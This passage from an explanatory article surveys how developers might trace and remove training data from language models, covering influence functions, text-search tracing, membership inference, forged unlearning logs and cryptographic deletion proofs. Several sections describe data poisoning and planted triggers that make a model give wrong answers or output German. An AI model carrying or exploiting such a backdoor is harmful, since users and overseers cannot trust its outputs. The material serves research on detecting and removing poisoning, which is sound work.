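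Partial cleaning could therefore make things worse. In the German experiment, a model trained on 30,000 lists, all poisoned, produced no German, while one trained on the same number of lists with 30% poisoned produced it 58.7% of the time. A developer who found 70% of the poison in the first set and replaced it with clean lists would have created the backdoor. Web corpora are unlikely to contain such a high share of poison, but a small fine-tuning dataset from a single bad source might.

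The researchers tested only small models, nearly always with LoRA fine-tuning, and did not test training from scratch. The effect also requires a feature, such as the name, that appears in the poisoned prompts but not in the clean ones. The researchers suggest that, before mixing data, developers remove or standardise features that reveal its source, but they haven't tested this. Whether or not it works, an auditor checking whether a dataset is safe should test it together with the data the developer will train on.

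## Tracing outputs back to training data

A developer whose model gives out the vet's address could start from that answer instead of from her list. Data attribution methods try to identify the training documents behind an output. If one worked here, the developer could build a forget set that included pages nobody had thought to list. Delta-Influence traced outputs well enough to remove backdoors from small image classifiers. Attribution might even find documents that only imply the address, because it ranks documents by their effect on the model, regardless of topic.

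### Influence functions

The obvious way to measure a document's contribution is to retrain the model without it and compare. Doing this for every document would take as many training runs as there are documents, so researchers usually estimate the result from the finished model with an influence function. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, set out the mathematics, which comes down to four steps:

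1. Suppose training has found the parameters with the lowest average loss over n documents. At that point, the gradients of all the documents cancel out.
2. Remove document z, whose gradient is g_z. The remaining gradients no longer cancel, and the imbalance is g_z/n.
3. The parameters move until the gradients cancel again. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which gives the change in the average gradient for any small move. The move Δ must satisfy HΔ = g_z/n, so Δ = (1/n)H⁻¹g_z.
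4. Take a query, meaning an output to trace, such as the vet's address in reply to a question about her. If g_q is the gradient of the loss on that output, the move changes this loss by about g_q · Δ.

The result is

change in query loss ≈ (1/n) × g_q · H⁻¹g_z

A positive value means that the model would be less likely to produce the address had it been trained without z, so z supported the answer. Step 3 is the same calculation that certified unlearning uses for linear models.

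The derivation assumes that training reached the minimum, that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it, and that the change is small. The first two assumptions fail for language models. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss has flat or downward-curving directions, so H may have no usable inverse. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the standard fix, which replaces H with an approximation that has no downward-curving directions and adds a damping term, as in certified unlearning.

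The repair makes the calculation possible but changes what it measures. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) interprets the score as the trained model's response when a sentence counts for slightly more, rather than as a direct prediction of what retraining without it would do. The third assumption is probably safe for one document among a billion, but not for a large group of documents.

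H is also enormous, with 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters. Practical methods differ mainly in how they avoid computing it. K-FAC and its refinement EK-FAC build an approximation from small matrices for each layer. TrackStar and TRAK compress the gradients first. The simplest methods leave H out and compare gradients directly.

### Two pages that each suffice

Suppose two pages in the corpus state the vet's address and a model can learn it from either. The loss on her address might be:

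| Pages in the corpus | Loss on the address |
|---|---|
| Neither | 4.6 |
| Either one | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.1 |

With both pages in the corpus, removing either one raises the loss by only 0.2, so each page gets a low score. If one page alone lowered the loss as much as both together, each would score zero. Most methods score a group by adding up its members' scores, which gives 0.4 here. But removing both pages raises the loss by 4.5, and the model can no longer produce the address.

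The effect of removing one document is called its leave-one-out effect, and *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) calls the effect of removing a set T the leave-T-out effect. The paper explains that adding up individual documents' scores is convenient because the set with the largest predicted effect is then the documents with the highest scores. This shortcut fails when documents duplicate each other.

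The total can also be too high. If a method scored each page by how much a model trained on neither would learn from it, each would score 4.3, and the total of 8.6 would be nearly twice the true value. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) mentions this over-counting of near-duplicates as a known fault of additive scores.

Scoring pages one at a time works poorly for scattered content. The more pages repeat the address, the less difference each one makes, so a developer who deletes only high-scoring pages may keep all of the pages that state it. A low score means that deleting the page alone would change little, but the page may still be harmful.

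Newer methods try to estimate group effects directly. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds a term for how examples affect each other's contributions. In six combinations of dataset and model, its predictions tracked the results of retraining much better than those of earlier influence methods did. *GRASP* (2026) predicts the effect of removing a whole subset and can score 100,000 subsets in five seconds. Someone still has to propose the subsets, because scoring every pair of documents in a corpus of a billion would take about 800,000 years at that speed.

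### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers often judge attribution methods by the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. As *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes it, the tester draws random subsets S₁, …, S_m of the training data and trains a model on each. For every subset, the tester measures the model's actual loss on a query and predicts it by adding up the scores of the documents in the subset. Then

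LDS = rank correlation of actual and predicted results over S₁, …, S_m

A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means its ranking was no better than chance.

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model. The paper's own method, also called LoRIF, builds on the earlier LoGRA and stores a heavily compressed gradient for each training example.

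| Method | LDS | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.01 | 0.15 seconds |
| Gradient similarity | 0.06 | 3.5 minutes |
| TrackStar | 0.26 | 4 minutes |
| LoGRA | 0.31 | 3.5 minutes |
| LoRIF | 0.34 | 5 minutes |
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 20 hours |

Another test of LoRIF deleted single examples from a set of 1,024. Random variation between training runs can hide the small effect of deleting one example, so the experiment was repeated with 50 pairs of runs. LoRIF's scores had a correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects.

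Even a much higher LDS wouldn't justify a targeted deletion, because the score measures how well a method predicts the effects of random removals. Suppose ten pages state the vet's address and each random subset leaves out half the corpus. Only about one subset in 1,024 leaves out all ten pages, so a test with a hundred subsets will probably never include the case that matters to her. A method could score well by correctly predicting that the model can still output the address when five or six of the pages are gone. LDS also compares only rankings, so a high score doesn't show how large any effect will be.

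The test also requires training many models, which isn't feasible for large ones. For these, Li and colleagues use the tail-patch score, which takes less compute. They train the model for one more step on the top-ranked examples and measure how much more likely the traced output becomes. An increase shows that the examples can teach the model the output, but not that a model trained without them would fail to produce it.

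### The largest models so far

Li and colleagues used LoRIF to trace outputs of Apertus-70B, an open model, to a set of 3.8 million of its fine-tuning examples. Apertus-70B has 70 billion parameters and is the largest model whose outputs have been traced to training data, up from the 52 billion Anthropic reached in 2023. LoRIF's stored gradients took up about 1.4 terabytes, and the system answered 1,000 queries in 14 minutes. Its tail-patch score was 0.39%, about twice that of LoGRA. Another language model rated the top-ranked example's relevance to each query at 2.9 out of 5 on average.

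Those examples came from fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues leave tests on a full original corpus to future work. At the same rate, a billion documents would need nearly 400 terabytes of storage, which a large company can afford. Computation is the bigger obstacle, because the system needs a gradient for every document. Language models usually see each document only a few times in training, so computing these gradients could require a sizeable share of the computation used for training.

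In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) traced abilities of OLMo3-7B to its original training corpus. They sampled 5.68 million of the corpus's 1.26 billion documents, less than half a percent, and computed attribution scores with *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), an open-source library. Scores for individual documents were too noisy to use, so the team averaged them over 576 categories, each combining a topic, such as literature, with a format, such as customer support.

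*Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026) checked its attribution scores by making the model forget high-scoring material and comparing the damage with that from forgetting random material on the same topics. The project page reports that targeted forgetting lowered accuracy on a social reasoning test by 1.6 percentage points more than random forgetting did. On three other tests the difference was at most 0.3 points, and on one of them random forgetting did more damage. The project took about 37,000 hours of chip time. Its method can show which broad kinds of text support an ability, but a developer who wants to remove one address or one technique needs scores for individual documents, and those were too noisy.

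### Do the top-ranked documents contain the answer?

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions on cases where they knew which sentences a model had learned from. For each property they chose, such as a point of grammar or a fact, they trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that their filters linked to the property. If only the model trained with those sentences learned the property, it must have learned it from them, so a good attribution method should rank them near the top.

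The results for the best method in each case varied by property. For phrases like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the target. The figure was 30% for reflexive pronouns, as in "the boy hurt himself", and for facts it was 35% in one corpus and 26% in Wikipedia. The tests were also easier than tracing an ordinary output, because the methods could rank sentences by the difference in influence between a right answer and a wrong one, and an ordinary output doesn't come with such a pair.

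Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant. For reflexives, they included sentences like "the boy hurt his knee". For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, for example Paris but not France. Some very short sentences, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", ranked highly because the method adjusts for gradient size, which gives a single name in a short sentence a lot of weight. A developer who traced the vet's address this way might get a list of pages that mention her street but not her.

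The models often kept facts even after the filter had removed their apparent sources. The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts that the corpus supported. Sindlinger and colleagues removed all the sentences they could find that linked the two halves of those facts and, for less common names, sentences that contained either half. The model trained on the remaining text lost only 261 of them. The filter could miss unusual names for things, and the model could sometimes predict the answer from related facts. Even perfect attribution to individual sentences might therefore not be enough to remove a fact.

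### Deleting the top-ranked documents

The most convincing test is to delete the top-ranked documents and retrain. Dai and colleagues did this with 15 points of grammar and small models trained on Wikipedia. For each point of grammar, they first set aside all the sentences that directly showed it, then deleted the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. In all five models and for every point of grammar, accuracy fell further than after deleting 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median extra drop was about 12 percentage points. Accuracy on the other points of grammar hardly changed.

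This is good evidence that influence functions can find implied content, since none of the deleted sentences matched the rules for direct evidence, and deleting the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test questions had less effect. But the models usually kept most of their accuracy, and a developer would have had to delete 60,000 good sentences for each partial drop in accuracy.

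Attribution can work much better against planted examples. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on science questions, including planted examples that taught it to give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appeared in certain contexts. Deleting the 10% of examples that their best attribution method ranked highest, then retraining, cut the attack's success rate from 81% to about 5%, with little change in accuracy on clean questions.

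How well the methods worked depended on what they were tracing. TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities at several points during training, performed best. The next table shows average precision, which is 1 if every poisoned example ranks above all the others. A random order scored 0.105.

| What TracIn traced | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Loss on the explanation | 0.10 |
| Loss on the whole response | 0.48 |
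| Margin of the wrong answer over its closest rival | 0.78 |
| The model's score for the wrong answer | 0.87 |

None of the other three gradient methods did better than about 0.22 with any of these measures. The researchers could choose the best combination because they had planted the poison. A developer who doesn't know which examples are poisoned would have to delete, retrain and test for each combination, and could do so only after discovering the trigger.

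*DATE-LM* (2025) reports a similar test with false facts planted in the training data, for example by replacing Italy with Canada. It removed the ten top-ranked examples for each fact and retrained. The retrained models repeated the false facts less often when attribution methods had chosen the examples to remove than when simpler baselines had.

### Where the errors come from

Li and colleagues argue that attribution methods often disagree because they measure different things. A score depends on which behaviour it measures, what happens to the training example (removal or a change of weight, for instance) and how the model then responds. In a simple image classifier for which they could compute exact scores, changing any of these choices could change the ranking of training examples, even with no approximation error. The exact ranking for a single extra training step had almost no correlation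 with the ranking for letting the model settle at its new minimum. A developer who wants to delete documents needs scores that predict the effect of deletion, and many popular methods measure something else.

#### Copies and distractors

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured the effect of redundancy directly. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, and varied the number of documents that stated each fact. With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 per fact, TRAK's share fell below 10%, and EK-FAC's fell from 70% to 45%. Adding distractors, which were documents phrased like the query but about a different function, reduced TRAK's success almost to zero.

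They trace the problem to the way the methods combine tokens. Only a few tokens in a document express the fact, but the standard score averages over all of them. Each token's gradient also contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, as in gradient ascent. Suppose the model has learned the vet's street name so well that p is 0.99, while an unrelated word in the same document has a probability of 0.2. The factors are then 0.01 and 0.8, so the unrelated word gets 80 times the weight. Repetition probably makes this worse, because a model assigns higher probabilities to text that appeared 50 times in its training data.

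Yu and colleagues removed the factor and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. For six methods, these two changes raised the share of correct documents found by an average of 35 to 72 percentage points. Removing the factor also helped on an existing dataset of real facts. When they deleted the top-ranked documents and retrained, the resulting drop in accuracy grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK. With both changes, it grew from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. But better retrieval doesn't solve the problem in the two-page example, because even if a method finds 49 of the 50 documents, the last one may be enough to teach the fact.

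#### The wrong training rule

Some methods follow the whole course of training instead of relying on the finished model, so they don't need to assume that it reached a minimum. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that these methods usually assume the simple update rule, in which each step is proportional to the gradient. Most developers use a rule called AdamW, which also depends on running averages of earlier gradients. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW. To test it, they left an example out of one training step, replayed the rest of the run and compared the actual effect with the prediction:

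| Model | Learning rate (step size) | Correlation, simple rule | Correlation, AdamW rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The remaining error comes mostly from treating each update as a straight-line change. It grows with the learning rate and the number of steps after the example. The largest gains are therefore weak evidence about original training, which typically uses higher learning rates and many more steps than these experiments. Documents used early in a long run are likely to be the hardest to trace.

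### Matching the text instead

A much simpler approach is to search the corpus for the words in the output. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a public tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is open. The tool compares a response with several trillion tokens of training data, highlights the passages that occur there word for word and shows the documents that contain them. This takes 4.5 seconds on average for a response of about 450 tokens.

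*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes the steps in its own version of the tool. From each position in the response, the software finds the longest run of tokens that occurs in the corpus, and drops runs that lie inside longer ones. It then estimates how rare each run is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens, so the vet's street name gets more weight than "is located in the". Finally, it retrieves documents that contain the rare runs. OLMoTrace also merges overlapping runs, so it can highlight a passage that never occurs as a whole in the corpus.

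A match shows that the words were in the corpus, but not that they caused the output. The model may have learned the address from other pages, or put a common phrase together by itself. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) also distinguishes surface overlap from causal influence.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's moral judgments and found that 86% of the tokens matched to training data were in its intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. The decision is presumably only a few words long, which may account for some of the difference. Still, finding training text that matches the wording of the model's reasoning or explanation does little to explain why it reached its decision.

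The search can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code after renaming the variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. Longer passages matched only in short fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. Any text search needs a definition of what counts as the same text, and deletion by n-grams has the same difficulty.

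Text matching has a clear advantage over influence scores for scattered content. If ten pages state the vet's address in the same words, a search can find all ten, and no page looks less important because the others exist. Yu and colleagues found that BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that gives more weight to rare words, did well regardless of the number of copies, partly because the invented functions had unique names. People's names and addresses are often nearly as distinctive.

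Deleting documents found this way can also work. In *Rewriting History* (2025), removing documents that a search had linked to particular facts reduced how many of those facts models learned, and BM25 was more effective than a search by meaning. For the vet, a developer's best option is probably to find candidate pages by text search, delete them all together and check what the next model outputs about her. Influence functions are more useful when the harmful documents share no wording with the output, as with implied content and some poisoned data.

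Both approaches require access to the training corpus, and influence functions also require the model's parameters. Most developers of commercial models publish neither, so the vet can't trace outputs herself.

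## Checking from outside whether data was used or removed

The vet can't search the corpus herself, so she might ask an auditor whether a given page was in it and, if so, whether the developer has removed the page's influence. Finding a trace of the page in the model would answer the first question. The second is harder to answer because the auditor has to show that no trace is left.

The checks an auditor can run depend largely on their access. An auditor who sees only outputs can question the model and, through some APIs, see the probability it gives to each token. An auditor with the parameters can compute the loss on any text and try the recovery tests described earlier. An auditor with the training records, which a regulator may be able to demand, can search the corpus directly but needs some assurance that the records are genuine.

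### Membership inference

Membership inference means testing from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training corpus. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) showed in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that this can work using only the outputs of classifiers trained by commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where a person's inclusion is itself sensitive.

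The usual clue is an unusually low loss, which suggests that the model has seen the text before. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, treat this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the developer trained the model without the text x. The auditor rejects it if the loss on x is below some threshold τ. Two probabilities describe how good the test is:

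detection rate = P(loss on x < τ | model trained with x)

false-alarm rate = P(loss on x < τ | model trained without x)

Both are probabilities over possible training runs for one fixed text. To measure the false-alarm rate for the vet's staff page, the auditor would need several models trained in the same way as the real one but without that page. Without them, the auditor can't know which losses are unusual, since a page full of stock phrases can have a low loss in a model that has never seen it. The strongest tests therefore compare the model with reference models, which are similar models the auditor knows have not seen the text.

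Even a small false-alarm rate can spoil the results. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 texts, of which 100 were in the corpus, with a test that detects 5% of members and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

| | In the corpus | Not in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Texts tested | 100 | 900 |
| Texts flagged | 5 | 9 |

Only 5 of the 14 flagged texts, or 36%, were in the corpus, and the test missed 95 others that were. If 500 of the 1,000 texts had been members, the same test would have flagged 30, of which 25 would have been members. An auditor rarely knows the share of members in advance, and researchers often test their methods on sets that are half members. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that the precision of LiRA, a leading method, falls from near-perfect to much lower when members are rarer and the model's developer has taken standard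 precautions against overfitting.

### How well the tests work on language models

Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, to run LiRA with 128 reference models at a time. When a model saw each document once and the amount of data suited its size, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest model. For a model with 140 million parameters, ten passes over the same data raised the AUC to 0.797, but developers of large models usually make far fewer passes.

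They also looked at the 1,000 texts that LiRA flagged most strongly in one model. Of these, 713 had been in the training data, compared with about 500 expected from picking at random. Even the easiest of the 713 to extract would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. So an auditor may be able to detect that a text was used in training even when the model can't practically reproduce it. Conversely, the retrained models of Liu and colleagues reproduced passages that were no longer in their corpus.

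Nobody outside a large company can train 128 reference models for a commercial chatbot. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods for detecting whether a text was in the training data, most of which need no reference models, on OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. It matched texts in the training data with texts outside it on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. It also dropped any outside text if at least 20% of its 13-token runs occurred in the corpus. The best average AUC was 0.68, achieved by one of the oldest and simplest methods, which compares the model's loss on a text with how far ordinary file compression shrinks that text. Larger models were only slightly easier to test.

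Curated maths problems were an exception. The better methods averaged an AUC of 0.88 on one well-known set. When the two groups were no longer matched, some AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, with both increases and decreases. A method that scores well on unmatched texts may only be detecting their age or subject.

#### A nearly ideal reference model

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran their tests under the most favorable conditions they could create. They used OLMo 2 1B because its developer publishes the training data and the exact order in which the model saw it. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents, nearly all matched in type, length and difficulty, and randomly chose which document of each pair to insert. Then they repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training with the chosen documents in place of some of the original text.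 The published model could serve as the reference, since the rest of its training data was identical.

A single exposure leaves a trace. When a document was new to the model and inserted once, it gained more probability than its partner in 85% of pairs. The extra gain averaged only about 2% per token and varied a lot between documents. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test detected 3.8% of the inserted documents. If 5% of the candidates were members, only 17% of the documents it flagged would be members.

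Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised detection to 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each type of document as well raised it to 31.4%, though this requires a supply of known non-members of every type. Short, formulaic posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange were much easier to detect than scientific papers. Repetition also made a large difference for papers:

| Copies of the paper in the corpus | Detected at 1% false alarms |
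|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 79% |

The figures for repeated papers are rough because each comes from only about a hundred pairs, but they suggest that scattered content, which is hard to remove, is relatively easy to detect. If the vet's register entry appears on eight directory sites, an auditor might find evidence that it was used. For a page that appears once, the auditor will usually get no useful answer, even with a far better reference model than a real audit would have.

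### Text that resembles the target

The pairs in this experiment also show how easily an auditor could mistake related text for the text itself. Scientific papers that the researchers held back gained about 4% in probability per token after the model saw other arXiv papers. Inserting a paper added only about 2% more. An auditor who compared the two models without matched papers would have measured mostly the effect of similar documents.

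Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests often mistake items very similar to a training example for training data. In their hypothetical case, an auditor presents such a test in court. The developer could discredit it by showing how often it wrongly flags similar items, even if its overall false-alarm rate is low.

Near-copies make the question unclear. If a test flags the newspaper article on the vet's list, the model may have seen only the other site's slightly reworded copy. Zhang, Das and colleagues ask whether "not trained on x" should cover a model trained on something almost identical to x. An auditor has to decide this before a false-alarm rate can be clearly defined, and the answer probably depends on the complaint. A newspaper that objects to copying would count the altered copy, but a developer accused of ignoring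 one site's terms of use might reasonably not count it.

### Why a positive test is weak proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that no membership test can prove that a commercial model was trained on an ordinary text. The accuser would have to show that the test's false-alarm rate is low, which requires knowing how the model would behave if the developer had left the text out. The accuser can't find this out because the corpus is secret and retraining costs too much. They examine three other ways to estimate the false-alarm rate and reject them all.

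One approach is to test texts published after the developer finished collecting data, which must be non-members. But newer texts mention newer events and may differ in style, so a model could score them differently for reasons unrelated to membership. Another approach is to compare texts from just before and just after the cutoff. These are more alike, but the method doesn't test older texts, and the developer may have collected the website's data long before the official cutoff.

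The third substitute compares a published text with unpublished versions, such as earlier drafts, which is the idea behind dataset inference, a method for testing whole collections. The comparison is skewed because a final version usually differs from a draft in quality, and because other people write about a text once it is published. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random and could just as easily have picked Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne" in the text of the book, because so many other people have written about him. A fair comparison would require rewriting every mention of Harry Potter on the web and retraining the model.

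The same problem affects less technical evidence. Some authors sued OpenAI partly on the ground that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but a model could learn to do that from the books' Wikipedia pages.

This argument is convincing for closed models but less decisive for open ones, where the data and training recipe are available. This access let Banaei and colleagues measure false alarms directly, and a reference model trained on the same data in a different order worked almost as well as their ideal one. A positive test could justify asking the developer of a closed model for its records, even if it would not be enough to decide a case.

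### Markers, collections and recitation

Some kinds of evidence avoid the problem. The first is a planted marker, also called a canary. Before publishing a page, its owner picks one code at random from N possible codes and puts it somewhere that readers won't see, such as the page's HTML. Later, the owner ranks all N codes by the model's loss. If no marked text was in the corpus, the choice of code had nothing to do with the model, and every code was equally likely to be the chosen one. Therefore

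P(published code is among the k lowest losses) ≤ k/N

With a million codes, the chance that a code lands in the lowest hundred by luck is at most one in 10,000, and the test doesn't require a reference model.

The vet could put a hidden code on her staff page, but not on the newspaper's website, and it wouldn't help with pages the developer has already collected. Cleaning software might remove the code but leave her address in. And a single exposure affects the model so little that a code that doesn't rank near the top doesn't prove the page wasn't used.

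A publisher could instead watermark its text with software that slightly favours a randomly chosen set of words. A model trained on enough of this text picks up the same bias. According to Zhang, Das and colleagues, a test can detect this bias with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark. One publisher's text could make up that share of a fine-tuning set, but most publishers contribute far less than 5% of a web corpus.

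#### Testing a whole collection

Combining weak evidence from many documents can show that a collection was used. Banaei and colleagues calculated that, with their ideal reference model, 13 matched pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting this at a 5% false-alarm rate. It would take 14 pairs with a reference model trained on its data in a different order, and 87 with a published version of the model from before the final stage of training.

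These numbers hold only if the comparison documents are similar in kind to the documents being tested. When the researchers compared 13 arXiv papers that the model had never seen with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Adding documents makes this error worse, because the difference between the two kinds of text doesn't average out. A newspaper could create a fair comparison by holding back some randomly chosen articles before publication, but the vet couldn't do this with only a few dozen assorted pages.

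#### Verbatim extraction

If a short prompt makes a model produce a long, unusual passage word for word, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. Claimants in several copyright lawsuits have relied on such output. Zhang, Das and colleagues accept it as sound evidence when the passage is long and unpredictable enough and the prompt doesn't reveal it.

Extracting a passage shows that its wording reached the model, but not from which document, since near-copies can be enough. That matters to the vet if she wants to know whether the developer used her staff page or a directory's copy of it, though it may not matter to a novelist, whose complaint is about the words. Failing to extract a passage also proves little, since the 713 texts were detected but practically unextractable.

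### Checking a deletion

A negative membership test is almost no evidence that a developer has deleted a page. In the experiment with the nearly ideal reference, the main test missed 96% of the documents that had been inserted once, so an auditor would expect a negative result even if the developer had done nothing. Researchers have therefore proposed checks designed to verify deletion, which *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides into two types.

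In backdoor verification, people plant a trigger in the data they supply, later ask the developer to delete that data, and check whether the trigger still works. In reproducing verification, the developer gives an auditor a log of the retraining run, with the batch used at each step and the parameters before and after. The auditor recomputes the steps and checks that no batch contains a deleted item.

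#### Forging

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that a developer can forge such a log, because different batches can have the same average gradient. For example, in a model with one parameter, a batch might contain the vet's page, with a gradient of 5, and another page with a gradient of 1. The average is 3. Two other pages with gradients of 2 and 4 also average 3, so they would move the parameter by the same amount. A dishonest developer could replace every batch that contained her page and present a log that never mentions the page but ends with exactly the model the developer already had.

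When a model has many parameters, training on a corpus without the item can usually reproduce them only approximately. But an auditor has to tolerate small differences, because chips round numbers slightly differently, and Thudi and colleagues found matches within that tolerance for standard models and datasets. They conclude that nobody can prove deletion by examining the parameters, since a corpus with the item and one without it can produce the same parameters. As with retraining, an auditor has to check the procedure instead.

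The vet has reason to care even if a corpus without her page could have produced the same model. A forger chooses the replacement batches by looking at the effect of her page, so the page still shapes the result. If the match were a coincidence, perhaps she would have no reason to care.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues took this further with a method in which the developer actually retrains without the deleted data, so every step in the log is correct. But the developer chooses batches from the remaining data that push the model in nearly the same direction as the deleted items would have. The new model passes both types of check and keeps some of the information from the deleted data. A developer might do this to avoid losing accuracy. The researchers also describe a less computationally demanding method that reuses the original training steps, but it passes only some of the checks.

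### Cryptographic proofs

A developer could prove that it ran the right procedure without opening its records to anyone. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, designed a scheme for this:

1. The developer publishes hashes of the model, the training set and a list of deleted records. These are commitments, because nobody can feasibly find a different model or dataset with the same hash.
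2. It also publishes a cryptographic proof that an agreed training procedure, run on the committed data, produces the committed model. Others can check the proof without seeing the data or the model.
3. When someone asks for a deletion, the developer moves the record to the deleted list and updates the model. It then proves that it followed the agreed procedure and that the training set and the deleted list have no record in common.
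4. The person receives a proof that their record is on the deleted list. Records can only be added to this list, so the developer can't put the same record back later without failing a check.

The researchers tried this on very small models. For a linear regression with ten features and 100 training examples, the proof of training took about four and a half minutes to produce, and the proof of removing ten examples by retraining took five. For the largest of their tiny neural networks, the proof of training took 24 minutes. They did not try to optimise this step.

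A later scheme, *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), needs less than a second for one training step on a batch of 50 examples, and the time grows in proportion to the number of steps. But the network used has only about 40 parameters, with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs. The 1.6-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues retrained is about 40 million times as large.

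*ZK-APEX* (2025) calls proofs of full retraining impractical and offers proofs for approximate unlearning instead. These proofs can be much faster. In the regression test above, the proof for an edit similar to gradient ascent took 53 seconds instead of five minutes. But the proof shows only that the developer ran the edit, and such edits often leave the content recoverable.

Another option is trusted hardware, a protected area of a processor that can certify which program it has run. Weng, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Proof of Unlearning*, combined it with SISA training, so the developer only has to certify the retraining of the affected parts. Their system also ties the answers users receive to the retrained model, to stop a company from proving the deletion on one model while still serving another. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points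 out that existing cryptographic proofs of unlearning don't verify that the updated model is the one in service.

Proofs of correct training don't stop a developer from choosing convenient batches. Wang and colleagues therefore require the developer to draw batches using random numbers that it can't control and others can verify. With 1,024 examples and batches of ten, a dishonest developer could otherwise choose from about 3 × 10²³ batches at each step. The random numbers limit it to the roughly 100 batches they produce in each pass over the data.

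#### Proving that a paraphrase is absent

All these proofs cover only exact records. If the developer proves that the newspaper article on the vet's list is no longer in the training set, the altered copy from the other website may still be in it, because that copy has a different hash. In the scheme of Eisenhofer and colleagues, even an identical article counts as a different record if it came from someone else, because each record includes an identifier. A dishonest developer could use this to put the article back under a false name. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem aside, since an honest contributor might have the same or similar data.

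Wang and colleagues try to detect such copies by requiring the developer to prove, before each training step, which examples in the batch have a gradient within a set distance of the deleted item's gradient. They measured the extra work only for a linear regression. Somebody also has to choose the distance, just as a developer who deletes by matching text has to choose how many tokens must match.

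Wang and colleagues leave open what should happen when the check finds a copy. The other website may have the right to supply its article, and people could abuse deletion requests to remove other people's data. The check would probably miss her brother's blog anyway, because the blog shares so little wording with the pages on her list.

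## What data-protection and copyright law asks of developers

When someone asks a developer to remove data, the developer's legal duty can apply to the training corpus, the model's parameters or its outputs. Legislators wrote most of the relevant statutes before large language models existed, and regulators and courts are still working out whether a duty to delete stored data extends to parameters trained on that data.

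### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR requires a company to erase someone's personal data on certain grounds, for example if the company used the data unlawfully or the person has withdrawn consent. Companies that train on web pages usually rely on legitimate interest instead of consent, so the people whose data they use usually have no consent to withdraw. Legitimate interest allows a company to use personal data for its own purpose if the use is necessary and the person's interests don't outweigh that purpose.

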